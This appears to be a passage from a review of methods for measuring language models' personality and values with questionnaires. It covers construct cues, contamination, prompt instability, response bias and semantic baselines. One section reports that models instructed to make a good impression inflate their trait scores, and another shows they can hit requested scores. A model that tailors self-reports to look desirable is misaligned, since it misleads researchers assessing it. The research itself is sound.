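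Removing the trait's name from an item does little to hide its construct. An item about labelling every jar in the kitchen is recognisable without the word "organized". *What Reaches Expert Review?* analysed 32,000 AI-written items, half from a process that allowed trait names and half from one that banned them. Encoders compared the items with five kinds of description, and the bare trait name was the weakest guide to an item's construct. Descriptions of typical behaviour worked much better. With these, the best encoders ranked the intended construct first for about 92 per cent of items. The result is partly circular, because the process that banned the names had used the same descriptions as instructions.

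Another remedy keeps the cue but removes the incentive to respond to it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* proposes items that have the model compare two statements of similar desirability. The model may recognise both traits, but neither choice makes it look better.

### Rewritten items and labels are opposite controls

A rewritten item and a label prompt both change a question's wording to find out what the answer depends on, but they remove different things.

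| Prompt | Example | Specific behaviour | Construct cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original item | makes plans and follows through with them | Yes | Fairly strong |
| Rewritten item | books the flights in January and is standing at the gate in June | Yes | Weaker |
| Label | Conscientiousness | No | As strong as possible |

A label prompt keeps only the cue. It can show whether incidental content has affected an answer, but not whether the model has recognised the construct, because the prompt already names it.

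Suppose a model scores 4.5 for conscientiousness on both the original items and the label (invented figures). The model may have recognised conscientiousness in the items and answered from its label prior both times, so the match doesn't show that the items' extra wording has no effect or that the score is sound. If the model scored 3.6 on the rewritten items, this explanation would become more likely, though the drop could also be due to the new items being more concrete. If it scored 4.5 again, recognition would be a less likely explanation, provided that the model had failed to recognise the rewritten items. The recognition test takes little effort, and researchers should run it on the model they are studying, since a fall in an encoder's accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee a similar fall in a language model's.

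### What models remember of the questionnaires

Rewriting an item also replaces its published text, so the experiment above reduced construct cues and contamination together. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) used five tasks to test how much 21 models knew about the questionnaires themselves. The tasks covered the BFI-44, the PVQ-40, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Short Dark Triad, which measures narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness.

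- **Item text:** given the questionnaire's name and an item number, write out the item. The score is the similarity in meaning to the real item, as measured by an encoder.
- **Missing word:** fill in the most informative word of an item, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved".
- **Construct:** given an item and the list of constructs, choose the one it measures (F1).
- **Scoring rule:** given an item and its construct, state how many points each answer option earns. The score is the average error in points.
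- **Target score:** choose the answer that would earn a given score, again measured by the average error.

| Model | Item text | Missing word | Construct | Scoring error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | .56 | .79 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .46 | .64 | .98 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| GLM-4.5 | .41 | .30 | .97 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .33 | .41 | .95 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
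| Qwen3-235B | .34 | .18 | .78 | 1.06 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | .16 | .33 | .88 | 2.29 | 0.60 |
| Average of 21 models | .31 | .39 | .94 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Guessing at random | – | – | .10 to .33 | 1.60 to 1.94 | 1.73 to 2.17 |

Han and colleagues see evidence of contamination in all of these tasks, but only the first two test memory. The construct task supplies the item and all the possible answers, so a model that had never seen the questionnaire could do well by reading the item. The sentence encoder matched 77 per cent of BFI-44 items to their constructs this way. Models also identified many of the constructs in Song and colleagues' rewritten items, which were new. The average of .94 therefore mainly measures construct cues.

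The same applies to the scoring rules. Anyone who knows what conscientiousness means can work out that agreeing with "tends to be lazy" should earn few points, and the prompt also reminded the model to reverse the scoring where necessary. Qwen3-235B was poor at stating the scoring rules and filling in missing words, yet it hit the target scores almost as accurately as GPT-5. So a model doesn't need to remember a questionnaire to produce whatever score it is asked for.

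The item-text task is the most convincing, and its results differ between models. As a baseline, Han and colleagues calculated how similar a construct's definition is to the items that measure it, which averages .32. The average model scored .31, so its text was no closer to the real item than a definition would be. GPT-5 scored well above the baseline, at .56 overall and .67 on the BFI-44 (where the baseline is also .32). It also supplied 84 per cent of the missing words on the BFI-44. Larger models within a family generally memorised more, so models newer than these have probably memorised at least as much as GPT-5.

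A model's success at filling in missing words is harder to interpret because it can guess some of them from the rest of the sentence. The average model got 57 per cent right on the PVQ-40, whose items are two sentences long and often repetitive, but only 34 per cent on the BFI-44. No model is known to be free of contamination, so none can be relied on as a baseline. New items written in the same style would be a reasonable substitute, since a model could only guess their missing words.

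None of the five tasks requires a model to describe itself. They measure a model's knowledge of a questionnaire, but they don't show that this knowledge changes its ordinary answers. Testing that would require separating the effect of the published text from the effect of cues about the construct.

| | Obvious cue | Weak cue |
|---|---|---|
| Published item | is talkative | The 10 BFI-44 items that the encoder failed to match |
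| New item | is chatty | is often the last to leave a conversation |

If a model answered "is talkative" and "is chatty" similarly but scored lower on items with weak cues, whether new or published, the cue would be the likely cause. If it answered published items the same way regardless of their cues, but answered new ones differently, memory would be more likely. Random paraphrases would not work here because they may keep or lose the cue by accident.

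### A name can bring its findings with it

A label prompt contains no questionnaire item for the model to recall, but the trait name alone could still cause contamination. "Conscientiousness" and "neuroticism" are technical terms that appear in the textbooks, articles and scoring keys in a model's training data. The model may have learned from these which traits go together, which ones predict success at work, and how earlier chatbots scored. Han and colleagues raise the concern that a model might reproduce the profiles described in the scientific literature.

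Researchers can test the effect of naming a classic psychology experiment by running the same task with and without the name. In Solomon Asch's conformity studies in the 1950s, people judged which of three lines matched another line after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about a third of the time. Researchers gave a text version of this task to gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They varied whether the prompt named the experiment, and whether it used the textbook lines or invented strings of symbols with the same structure. The figures below are the percentages of wrong answers that followed the group, each from 120 trials.

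| | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook version | 0% | 83% |
| Altered version | 0% | 39% |

Without the name, the model did not follow the group, even in the textbook version, which was almost certainly in its training data. With the name, it often stated the correct answer and then switched to the group's. It also conformed when the name appeared with the invented symbols, so changing the content did not remove the name's influence. In two Llama models, however, conformity stayed below 1 per cent in all four conditions.

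The name had a similar effect on framing, the tendency to prefer a safe option when a choice is described in terms of gains and a gamble when it is described in terms of losses. gpt-oss-120B showed almost no framing effect until the prompt named it. The effect then appeared in both versions, and was larger in the altered one. A model that was only repeating the famous result should have shown the reverse. It may instead have learned the general idea of a framing experiment and applied it to the new scenario. (There was only one scenario of each kind, so the difference between them could be accidental.)

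But naming the experiment made almost no difference to anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand, and it did not produce a sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of the money or effort already spent on it. Where a name did matter, it may also have worked as an instruction. A model told it is in a conformity experiment could take this as a request to conform, whether or not it has learned Asch's results. Giving the wrong name would help to distinguish following the name from recalling the results. If the model still conformed when a conformity task was labelled as an anchoring study, it would not simply be following the name.

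A trait name is less specific than the name of an experiment and doesn't by itself imply a particular answer. But it carries the same kind of risk, so cutting the prompt down to the name can't remove that risk. Adding a definition may not help, because the model may have seen the definition in training too. Schwartz's definition of hedonism, for example, appears word for word in Song and colleagues' article and with one word changed in Han and colleagues'. Combining an invented name with a newly worded definition would be safer, because it removes both the familiar term and the published text. The model might still recognise the construct from the definition's meaning, so the researcher would need to run the recognition test on that prompt as well.

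## How much answers change with paraphrase, instructions and answer options

A difference in answers between an item prompt and a label prompt means little unless it is larger than the differences between paraphrases of the same item, which can be large. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave personality questionnaires to 25 open models, using 250 random question orders and 100 paraphrases of each question. Earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation, so the order could affect later answers. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Paraphrasing produced more spread than reordering alone in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but made no reliable difference in 19 smaller ones. Rewriting the questions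 to suit language models ("Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects") did not make the answers more stable.

Changes in wording affect a label prompt, which is a single question, more than a full scale. If wording shifted each answer independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of ten items would have a standard deviation of only about 0.1, while the label would keep the full 0.3. Incidental wording could then easily produce a half-point gap between a scale and a label.

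### Separating the persona from the rest of the prompt

*The Unsampled Truth*, which took its item paraphrases from Tosato and colleagues, also varied the text around the item. The researchers had 13 open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, answer as five fictional people. A questionnaire should pick up the differences between these personas. The other four parts of the prompt varied in ways that were meant to leave the meaning unchanged:

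- the wording of the persona description
- the task instruction
- the wording of the item
- the symbols for the answer options (1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e or x1–x5)

With five versions of each part and five personas, there were 3,125 prompts per item. For each prompt, the researchers read the probabilities of the five options. They compared these distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. On a five-point scale it is

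$$W_1(P,Q)=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)\right|$$

where $F(k)$ is the probability of an answer of $k$ or lower. The two invented distributions for "Am always prepared", with expected scores of 3.75 and 3.40, are 0 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.35 apart, which here equals the difference in expected scores. The distance also detects changes in spread. A model that is certain of 3 and one that is split evenly between 2 and 4 have the same expected score, but the distance between them is 1.

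The table shows the average distance between two prompts for the same persona and item, for the smallest and largest model in each family.

| Family | BFI-44, smallest | BFI-44, largest | Short Dark Triad, smallest | Short Dark Triad, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (1B, 8B) | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Ministral (3B, 14B) | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B, 14B) | 1.05 | 0.58 | 1.06 | 0.73 |
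| Gemma-4 (E2B, E4B) | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

Two supposedly equivalent prompts typically gave answers that differed by half a step to a full step on the scale. Larger models were more consistent in two of the four model families. Failure to follow the answer format can't fully explain the differences, since the two largest Qwen models put almost no probability on invalid answers and their answers still differed by about 0.6 of a step on the BFI-44.

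To find out which parts of the prompt were responsible, the researchers split the variation much as an analysis of variance would. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the answers to prompts $i$ and $j$, the total variation over $N$ prompts is $SS_T=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2$. The same calculation restricted to prompts that share a version of part $k$ gives the variation within versions, $SS_W(k)$. The share that part $k$ explains is

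$$R_k^2=\frac{SS_T-SS_W(k)}{SS_T}.$$

The artifact share of explained variation (ASV) then compares the four parts that should not matter, the set $A$, with the persona, which should:

$$\text{ASV}=\frac{\sum_{k\in A}R_k^2}{\sum_{k\in A}R_k^2+R_{\text{persona}}^2}.$$

Suppose the instruction explains 15 per cent of the variation, the option symbols 10, the item wording 3, the persona wording 2 and the persona itself 20. The ASV is 30/50, or 60 per cent. The remaining 50 per cent of the variation comes from combinations, such as an instruction that raises scores only when the options are letters. Because the formula adds up four artifacts and compares them with one persona, the ASV can exceed 50 per cent even when the persona explains more than any single artifact, as it does here. If all five explained equal amounts, the ASV would be 80 per cent.

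In most of the models, changing the instruction or the option symbols affected answers more than paraphrasing the item or persona did. Qwen models were especially sensitive to instructions and Llama models to symbols. The persona explained almost none of the variation in answers in the smallest Qwen and Llama models. It explained more in larger models, but even at 14 billion parameters the ASV exceeded 50 per cent for some BFI-44 items. On the Short Dark Triad, the median ASV was between 80 and 100 per cent in most models.

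The choice of personas probably raised these figures. One persona is a 28-year-old who enjoys street photography, yoga and late-night coding, which gives a model little basis for judging how manipulative she is. The researchers acknowledge that the personas may contain too little information about the traits. Some of the versions treated as equivalent also differ slightly in meaning. One of the five instructions includes the example "you are someone who likes to spend time with others", which is practically an extraversion item.

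The study can't show how large the artifact share is in today's leading models, which have far more than 14 billion parameters. Tosato and colleagues found that wording still matters in much larger open models, but they did not estimate what share of the variation was artifact.

Using the same instruction or symbol set for items, definitions and labels cancels out its general effect when they are compared. But combinations of prompt parts accounted for much of the variation, so the gap between an item and a label under one instruction may shrink or reverse under another.

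### Answer options in newer models

Stronger models also show these effects. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, in 1.35 million trials. Huang asked in some trials whether the model approved of an action and in others whether it opposed it. This is much like pairing an item with a reverse-scored one, since a model that says "yes" to one question should say "no" to the other. Huang also varied which answer came first, to separate a preference for a word from a preference for a position.

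On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a total bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the last option. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the same test, at −0.08. But when Huang relabelled the answers A and B, GPT-5.6-Luna favoured whichever letter stood for the affirmative answer, by 0.42. In the yes/no questions, "yes" is always the affirmative answer, so a preference for the word "no" could cancel this preference and hide it.

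More reasoning reduced some of these biases but did not remove them all. Luna's preference for the affirmative answer fell only to 0.22. Letting the models state a decision in their own words worked better. A second model classified the decisions, and its classifications agreed well with separate numerical ratings of the same dilemmas (median correlation .87).

The direction of the bias is hard to predict. Researchers who survey people usually worry about acquiescence, a tendency to agree with whatever the question says. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that an earlier generation of models leaned towards "no" instead, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement.

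### A model that always answers "4"

The most extreme response bias is to ignore the question. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 instruction-tuned models, and five of them gave the same number for all 300 items of an IPIP personality questionnaire. Suppose that number is 4. Reverse-scoring turns a 4 into a 2, so the model's trait score depends entirely on how many of the trait's items are reverse-scored. The last column shows a second model, which answers based on the content of the items and has a true score of 4.

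| Share of items reverse-scored | Always answers "4" | Answers from content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 40% (IPIP conscientiousness, 4 of 10 items) | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| All | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Without reverse-scored items, the two models look identical. In general, let $\theta$ be the trait, $b$ the response bias and $p$ the share of reverse-scored items. The bias raises the score on directly scored items to $\theta+b$ and lowers it on reverse-scored items to $\theta-b$, so the scale score is

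$$T=\theta+(1-2p)\,b.$$

The bias cancels only when exactly half the items are reverse-scored. With any other mix, a researcher can still separate the two by scoring both kinds of item on their own. If $F$ is the average for the directly scored items and $R$ the average for the others after reverse-scoring, then

$$\hat\theta=\frac{F+R}{2},\qquad \hat b=\frac{F-R}{2}.$$

For the model that always answers "4", $F=4$ and $R=2$, which gives a trait estimate of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1.

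Meyer and colleagues compared the models with 20,993 people who had taken the same questionnaire, which measures each trait with items worded in opposite directions. People who agree with "I worry about things", for example, tend to disagree with "I keep my cool". Across people, the raw averages for the two kinds of item correlated between −.69 and −.82, depending on the trait. Across models, the correlations were positive, from .61 to .81, so models that agreed more with one kind of item also tended to agree more with the other. If $\rho$ is this correlation, the share of the variation between respondents that is due to bias is $(1+\rho)/2$. This is 9 to 16 per cent for people and 81 to 90 per cent for models. Leaving out the five models that gave a constant answer reduces the figures for models only slightly, to between 78 and 87 per cent.

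These shares describe differences between models, so they are easy to misread. If developers had trained all the models towards the same trait profile, their traits would barely differ, and even a small bias could account for most of the remaining differences. The choice of models also matters, because half of them had at most about 7.5 billion parameters.

The size of the bias is therefore worth checking separately. Across the personality and risk scales that had both kinds of item, average bias was 0.48 in the 46 open models and 0.23 in the ten proprietary models, which are the kind most people use. The average person's bias was 0.09. Proprietary models did best on agreeableness and conscientiousness, where their bias was about the same as the median person's.

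Response bias can also make a scale look reliable. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 scales and tasks, including measures of risk-taking. Where few or no items were reverse-scored, the models' answers had internal consistency coefficients of .85 to .96, which psychologists would usually consider good or excellent. Consistency fell to around zero where about half of the items were reverse-scored. The correlation between the share of reverse-scored items and the average correlation between items was −.95 for models and −.41 for people. The correlation for models stayed strong when the researchers used answer probabilities instead of written answers, and when they reversed the order of the answer options throughout.

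The choice of items also affects a model's whole profile. Most models, including Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, had clearly different profiles when scored only on the direct items than when scored only on the reverse-scored ones. The average person's two profiles were nearly the same. Someone could make a model look risk-seeking or cautious by choosing which items to include, without changing the model or the prompt template.

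Reverse-scoring also has to be done correctly. *Probable but Not Valid* rescored an earlier audit of simulated survey respondents, reversing the models' answers to 13 reverse-scored items before comparing them with the human answers. The audit's main conclusion held, but the ranking of the models changed.

### When agreement between levels is only response bias

A model that always answers "4" gives the same answer to a directly scored item, a definition and a label. A researcher who compared the three would find no difference and might conclude that the result is robust to wording. Less extreme biases have the same effect, because a tendency to choose high numbers or to agree does not depend on how much text describes the construct.

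At the item level, reverse-scored items can expose the problem. A label prompt usually has no reversed counterpart. Researchers can sometimes add an opposite label, or they can reverse the answer options so that 1 means "Very Accurate" and 5 means "Very Inaccurate". These two controls detect different biases, as the following invented scores illustrate, all shown after any necessary reversal.

| How the model answers | "Conscientiousness" | "Conscientiousness", options reversed | "Carelessness" |
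|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the number 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Always chooses "Moderately Accurate" | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Answers from the trait | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Chooses whatever sounds good | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Reversing the answer options detects a preference for a particular number but not a preference for agreeing. Using the opposite label detects both, but it has to be a true opposite, and many constructs don't have one. "Introversion" works as the opposite of extraversion, but the opposite of hedonism is hard to name, and "thought" in the brain-scan experiments has none.

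Meyer and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, reversing the answer options for half of the items in a questionnaire. When a label is presented repeatedly, the options could likewise be reversed in half of the presentations. According to the table, this would remove a preference for a particular number but not a preference for agreement, so it could only partly replace an opposite label.

Using many labels is another option. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 single words on 14 properties, such as how exciting or how moral each word is. These were ratings of words rather than of the models themselves, but the prompts are otherwise close to label prompts. For word $i$, model $j$ and repetition $k$, they divided each rating into

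$$y_{ijk}=\mu+\tau_i+\beta_j+\iota_{ij}+\epsilon_{ijk}.$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the part of the rating of word $i$ that the models share, $\beta_j$ is model $j$'s tendency to rate everything higher or lower, $\iota_{ij}$ is model $j$'s particular response to word $i$, and $\epsilon_{ijk}$ is random variation. With so many words, a model's general tendency to give high ratings is easy to distinguish from a high rating of one word. The models' particular responses accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8 per cent for ratings of pleasantness to 34.0 per cent for ratings of association with gender.

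Real differences between models can remain after response bias is removed. A study of labels could use the same method with several dozen trait names, but three or five would be too few. The method would still not detect any bias that all the models share, because that bias is included in the overall mean $\mu$.

Repeating a questionnaire does not solve the problem. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that answers from repeated administrations contain stable information about which model is answering, and concluded that the profiles are "neither arbitrary prompt artefacts nor prompt invariant". But Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response bias is also fairly stable, at least within the same type of questionnaire. A model's recognisable profile can therefore consist largely of its habits in using a rating scale.

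### Answers that sound good

Reverse-scoring can't remove the effect of social desirability (the last row of the table above). A model trained to give socially desirable answers will reject "carelessness", just as a conscientious one would. In Meyer and colleagues' analysis, such answers count towards the trait rather than response bias.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* measured how much models improve their personality scores when told to make a good impression. The researchers gave nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 50 invented personas with known Big Five profiles. The models answered 60 statements as each persona, both when told to be as honest as possible and when told to make a really good impression. The second instruction shifted all five traits in the desirable direction in every model, and all 45 shifts were statistically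 significant.

They then arranged the same 60 statements in 30 pairs and asked which statement in each pair was more accurate. The two statements measured different traits but were about equally desirable. For example, they paired "Get chores done right away" with "Make friends easily", both rated 8.07 out of 9 for desirability. In this format the instruction to make a good impression had far less effect, and only 4 of the 45 shifts were still significant. The paired format was somewhat worse at recovering the personas' intended profiles, possibly because it collected 30 answers instead of 60.

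An explicit instruction to impress shows what a model can do, which may be more than it does in an ordinary questionnaire, but it could still be useful at all three levels. If a model's ordinary answer to "conscientiousness" were already as high as its answer under the instruction, while its ordinary answers to the items were lower, the model would probably be giving more desirable answers to the label than to the items. The researcher would have to check that the label score was not just at the top of the scale. Researchers could also make a model choose between two labels, such as "conscientiousness" and "agreeableness", provided that they are about equally desirable.

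Desirability also appeared in a much broader comparison. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from personality to anxiety and empathy, and calculated one score per questionnaire. The first principal component, which is the weighted combination of scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models, accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variation. The second accounted for only 12.0 per cent. Questionnaires meant to measure quite different things therefore largely separated the models along the same dimension.

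To find out what the component represents, three psychology students rated 300 of the items on six properties, without seeing the models' answers. The researchers could match 289 of these items to the models' results. After adjustment for the other properties, models high on the component tended to agree more with items about inner life, such as feelings and bodily sensations (standardised coefficient 0.23), and less with socially desirable items (−0.41). The coefficients for the other four properties were not distinguishable from zero.

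The six properties together explained 22.1 per cent of the variation in how strongly items were related to the component, leaving most of it unexplained. A general tendency to agree would be hard to detect in this analysis because it would strengthen the relationship for all items alike. The component may therefore include some of the response bias that Meyer and colleagues found.

Replacing an item with a trait label can remove the reference to feelings, which makes a change in score hard to interpret. A model that agrees with "Often feel blue" is claiming a feeling, and a model trained not to present itself as human may reject the item for that reason alone. The label "neuroticism" names a trait without describing any particular feeling. If the score rises when the label replaces the item, the model may only have become more willing to answer, without appearing more neurotic in other ways.

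Plisiecki and colleagues also asked the models to answer as a typical human, which lets a model agree with a statement about feelings without claiming to have them. The models' scores on items where this instruction reduced disagreement among the models correlated .86 with the component. A researcher could use the same instruction with items and labels. If the gap between "Often feel blue" and "neuroticism" then disappeared, the model's tendency not to claim feelings would be a likely cause of the original gap.

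## Whether shared word meaning explains agreement between prompts

Even after a researcher has ruled out response bias and socially desirable answering, a model may give nearly the same score to "Am always prepared", a definition of conscientiousness and the trait's name alone. The match may only reflect the similar meanings of the three texts. A program trained on a vast amount of text will tend to respond similarly to texts with similar meanings, whether or not it has anything resembling the trait.

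Researchers first raised this problem for human surveys. *Measuring the menu, not the food* (2024) describes a 2014 study of the Multifactor Leadership Questionnaire in which a text-analysis program received only the wording of the items. Overlap in meaning between items predicted around 80 to 90 per cent of the pattern in people's answers, depending on the model's assumptions. A survey like this may partly record which sentences mean similar things, rather than how leaders behave.

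### Turning meaning into numbers

To test this explanation, researchers need a measure of similarity in meaning. The list of numbers that a sentence encoder computes from a text is called an embedding. Researchers usually compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$ by their cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an invented example.

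| Text | Embedding | Similarity to "Conscientiousness" | Similarity to "Neuroticism" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am always prepared | (2, 2, 1) | .89 | .11 |
| Efficient and organized versus sloppy and careless | (1, 2, 2) | .89 | .00 |
| Get stressed out easily | (2, −2, −1) | .00 | .78 |
| Conscientiousness | (2, 1, 2) | 1.00 | .44 |

The embedding of "Neuroticism" is (2, −2, 1). Each embedding has length 3, so the similarity between "Am always prepared" and "Conscientiousness" is (2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2) / (3×3) = 8/9, or .89.

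The semantic baseline is the result a researcher would predict from such similarities alone, without any answers from respondents. In this example, it predicts that the item, definition and name for conscientiousness will get similar answers, and that "Get stressed out easily" will get different ones. If a model answers this way, its answers add no information beyond what the wording already predicts.

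Cosine similarity is a crude measure of meaning because it hardly registers contradiction. *COMPASS 2.0* (Baihan Lin, 2026) compared an example remark with a statement about the therapist-client relationship and with the reverse of that statement. The cosine similarity was .68 for the statement and .71 for its reverse. A model trained to judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another scored them 0.09 and −0.99. A cosine baseline can therefore predict that two items will be related, but not whether positively or negatively.

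The raw cosine values are also hard to interpret, because embeddings from the same encoder tend to point partly in the same direction. To interpret a cosine of .6, the researcher needs to know the typical cosine between unrelated texts.

### How well wording predicts people's answers

Ravenda, Preti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs*, used answers from 39,775 people to the DASS-42, a 42-item questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress, and from about a million people to a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. For each pair of items, they calculated the similarity of the texts and the correlation between people's answers, then checked how closely the two sets of values agreed. They ignored the sign of the correlation when looking for the most closely related items. For the Big Five, they checked agreement separately for each trait and averaged the results.

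With the best of ten encoders, the similarity between two items' text correlated with the correlation between people's answers to them at .77 on the DASS-42 and .69 on the Big Five. For 30 of the 42 DASS-42 items, the item closest in meaning was also the one with the most strongly correlated answers.

Other studies have found similar or weaker relationships. *SEMbeddings* (2025) used 96 items and data from 31,697 people, and *Deep Semantics Analysis for Scale Development* (2026) used a 58-item test. *A tutorial on open-source large language models for behavioral science* (2024) compared a small encoder with a much larger one on personality items.

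| Source | Correlation between text similarity and human correlations |
|---|---|
| Ravenda and colleagues, DASS-42 | .50 to .77, depending on the encoder |
| Ravenda and colleagues, Big Five | .20 to .69, depending on the encoder |
| *SEMbeddings* | .67 |
| *Deep Semantics Analysis for Scale Development* | .57 (rank correlation) |
| *A tutorial on open-source large language models* | .14 to .39, depending on the encoder |

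The comparison depends heavily on the encoder, because a weak one gives a low baseline that almost any language model will exceed. It also depends on how items are combined. In *Measuring How LLMs Internalize Human Psychological Concepts* (Hamada, Fujisawa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 rated the similarity of items from eight psychological scales. The median rating for each pair of scales correlated .73 with human data, but the mean rating correlated only .41. Researchers should choose the encoder and the method of combining items before they look at the model's answers.

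The link between text similarity and people's answers does not show that questionnaires measure only language. *SEMbeddings* points to the lexical hypothesis, according to which languages develop words for the human differences that matter most. "Nervous" and "anxious" may be similar words partly because nervous people are often anxious. If so, text similarity predicts answers because language reflects real patterns of behaviour. Even the correlation of .77 leaves about 40 per cent of the variation unexplained, since .77² is .59.

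This defence works less well for a language model's description of itself. People's answers can depend on their own behaviour as well as on the words, whereas a model could reproduce the same pattern from text about people.

### Scales whose names and contents do not match

The semantic baseline doesn't always predict agreement between an item prompt and a label prompt. In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, Wulff and Mata (2025) embedded the IPIP's 4,452 items and 277 construct labels. They represented each of the IPIP's 459 scales by the average of its items' embeddings. On average, a scale was more than two standard deviations closer to its own label than to the other labels.

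When definitions from the American Psychological Association's dictionary replaced the scales' names, they matched the scales less well than the names did, even on the scales for which a definition was available. Definitions written by GPT-4 did about as well as the names, and putting the name into a short sentence didn't help. So a definition does not necessarily fall halfway between a scale's name and its items. If a model answers a definition prompt differently from both the name and the items, the definition may describe something else.

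The average also hides many poor matches. Only 244 of the 459 scales had their own label among the five closest. For the other 215, the label ranked about 47th on average.

Wulff and Mata found 340 candidate jingle fallacies, which are pairs of scales with similar names but different contents, and 164 candidate jangle fallacies, which are pairs with different names but similar contents. These totals depend on their cut-offs, which they derived by assuming that the IPIP covers between 5 and 100 distinct constructs.

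Two scales called "orderliness" have a similarity of only .3. One contains items such as "leave a mess in my room", while the other contains items such as "dislike routine". If a researcher replaced the second scale's items with the word "orderliness" and the model's score changed, the cause might be that the word suggests tidiness, rather than that the items' linguistic overhead was removed. The researcher could detect this mismatch beforehand by checking which labels are closest in meaning to the scale.

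In the opposite case, a conscientiousness scale and an organization scale from different questionnaires share seven items, so their scores are bound to agree. This agreement can't show how a model handles the two names.

Wulff and Mata had further trained their encoder on 200,000 pairs of items using data from people's answers, so it is not a purely semantic baseline. Its predictions correlated .96 with the human correlations for items it had trained on, compared with .64 for other items. Researchers who want to know what wording alone can predict should use an encoder without this training.

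### Short texts and the encoder

In the invented example, "Conscientiousness" and "Neuroticism" have a similarity of .44, although neither is close to the other trait's item. An encoder may represent them similarly because both are single technical nouns. Baihan Lin's study contains a hint that this happens with real embeddings.

Lin collected 702 items and definitions from 35 sets, covering clinical symptoms, personality, well-being and other domains, and found each text's nearest neighbour among the others. In the median set, only 5 per cent of items had their nearest neighbour in another domain, and with a second encoder none did. Of 49 definitions from the Research Domain Criteria, a framework for research on mental disorders, 82 per cent had a nearest neighbour in the same domain, compared with 18 per cent expected by chance.

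The clearest exception was the Ten-Item Personality Inventory, whose items are pairs of adjectives. Seven of its ten items were closest to a text from another domain, usually a one-word item name from a scale that clinicians use to rate symptoms. The encoder may have grouped these texts partly because they are short.

Lin did not test this explanation, and it can't account for every exception, because the WHO-5, a well-being questionnaire made up of full statements, was also one. Two of its five items were closest to another domain. Testing the explanation properly would mean embedding the same constructs as names, adjective pairs and sentences, and checking whether their neighbours change.

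If brevity does have this effect, the encoder will overestimate the similarity between names of different constructs and underestimate the similarity between a name and a full item. The baseline for label prompts will then predict too much agreement in the first case and too little in the second. A model that treated a name and a full item alike could seem to exceed the baseline merely because the encoder's similarity estimate was too low.

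Researchers can avoid much of this by comparing texts of the same form. For each item, they can rank all the candidate names by similarity to it, as Wulff and Mata did for each scale. Because every candidate is a bare name, none gains much advantage from being short.

### Structure without information about a person

COMPASS 2.0 also shows how wording can produce a convincing pattern of answers by itself. Lin's method scores what people say in an interview by its similarity to questionnaire items. If $A$ contains the item embeddings as columns and $e$ is the embedding of a stretch of speech, the item scores are $p=A^{\top}e$, and their covariance is

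$$\mathrm{Cov}(p)=A^{\top}\Sigma A,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the speech embeddings. If speech varies equally in all directions, $\Sigma=\sigma^2 I$ and the covariance is proportional to $A^{\top}A$, the table of similarities between the items. Two questions about sleep will then have correlated scores even if the interviews contain no information about anyone's sleep.

In interviews with 189 people, the correlations among these scores resembled the correlations among people's own questionnaire answers ($r$ = .42 with one encoder). After Lin adjusted for the wording of the items, the resemblance fell to .03. In a second sample of 86 people, it fell from .36 to .13.

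Lin also assigned the questionnaires to the wrong people. The resemblance between the two patterns stayed exactly the same, because reordering people doesn't change the correlations between items. But a depression score from the support-or-contradiction model correlated .54 with people's own scores when the pairs were correct, and only between −.15 and .14 when they were random. A model can therefore reproduce which constructs go together without accurately scoring any particular person.

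### Models that exceed the baseline

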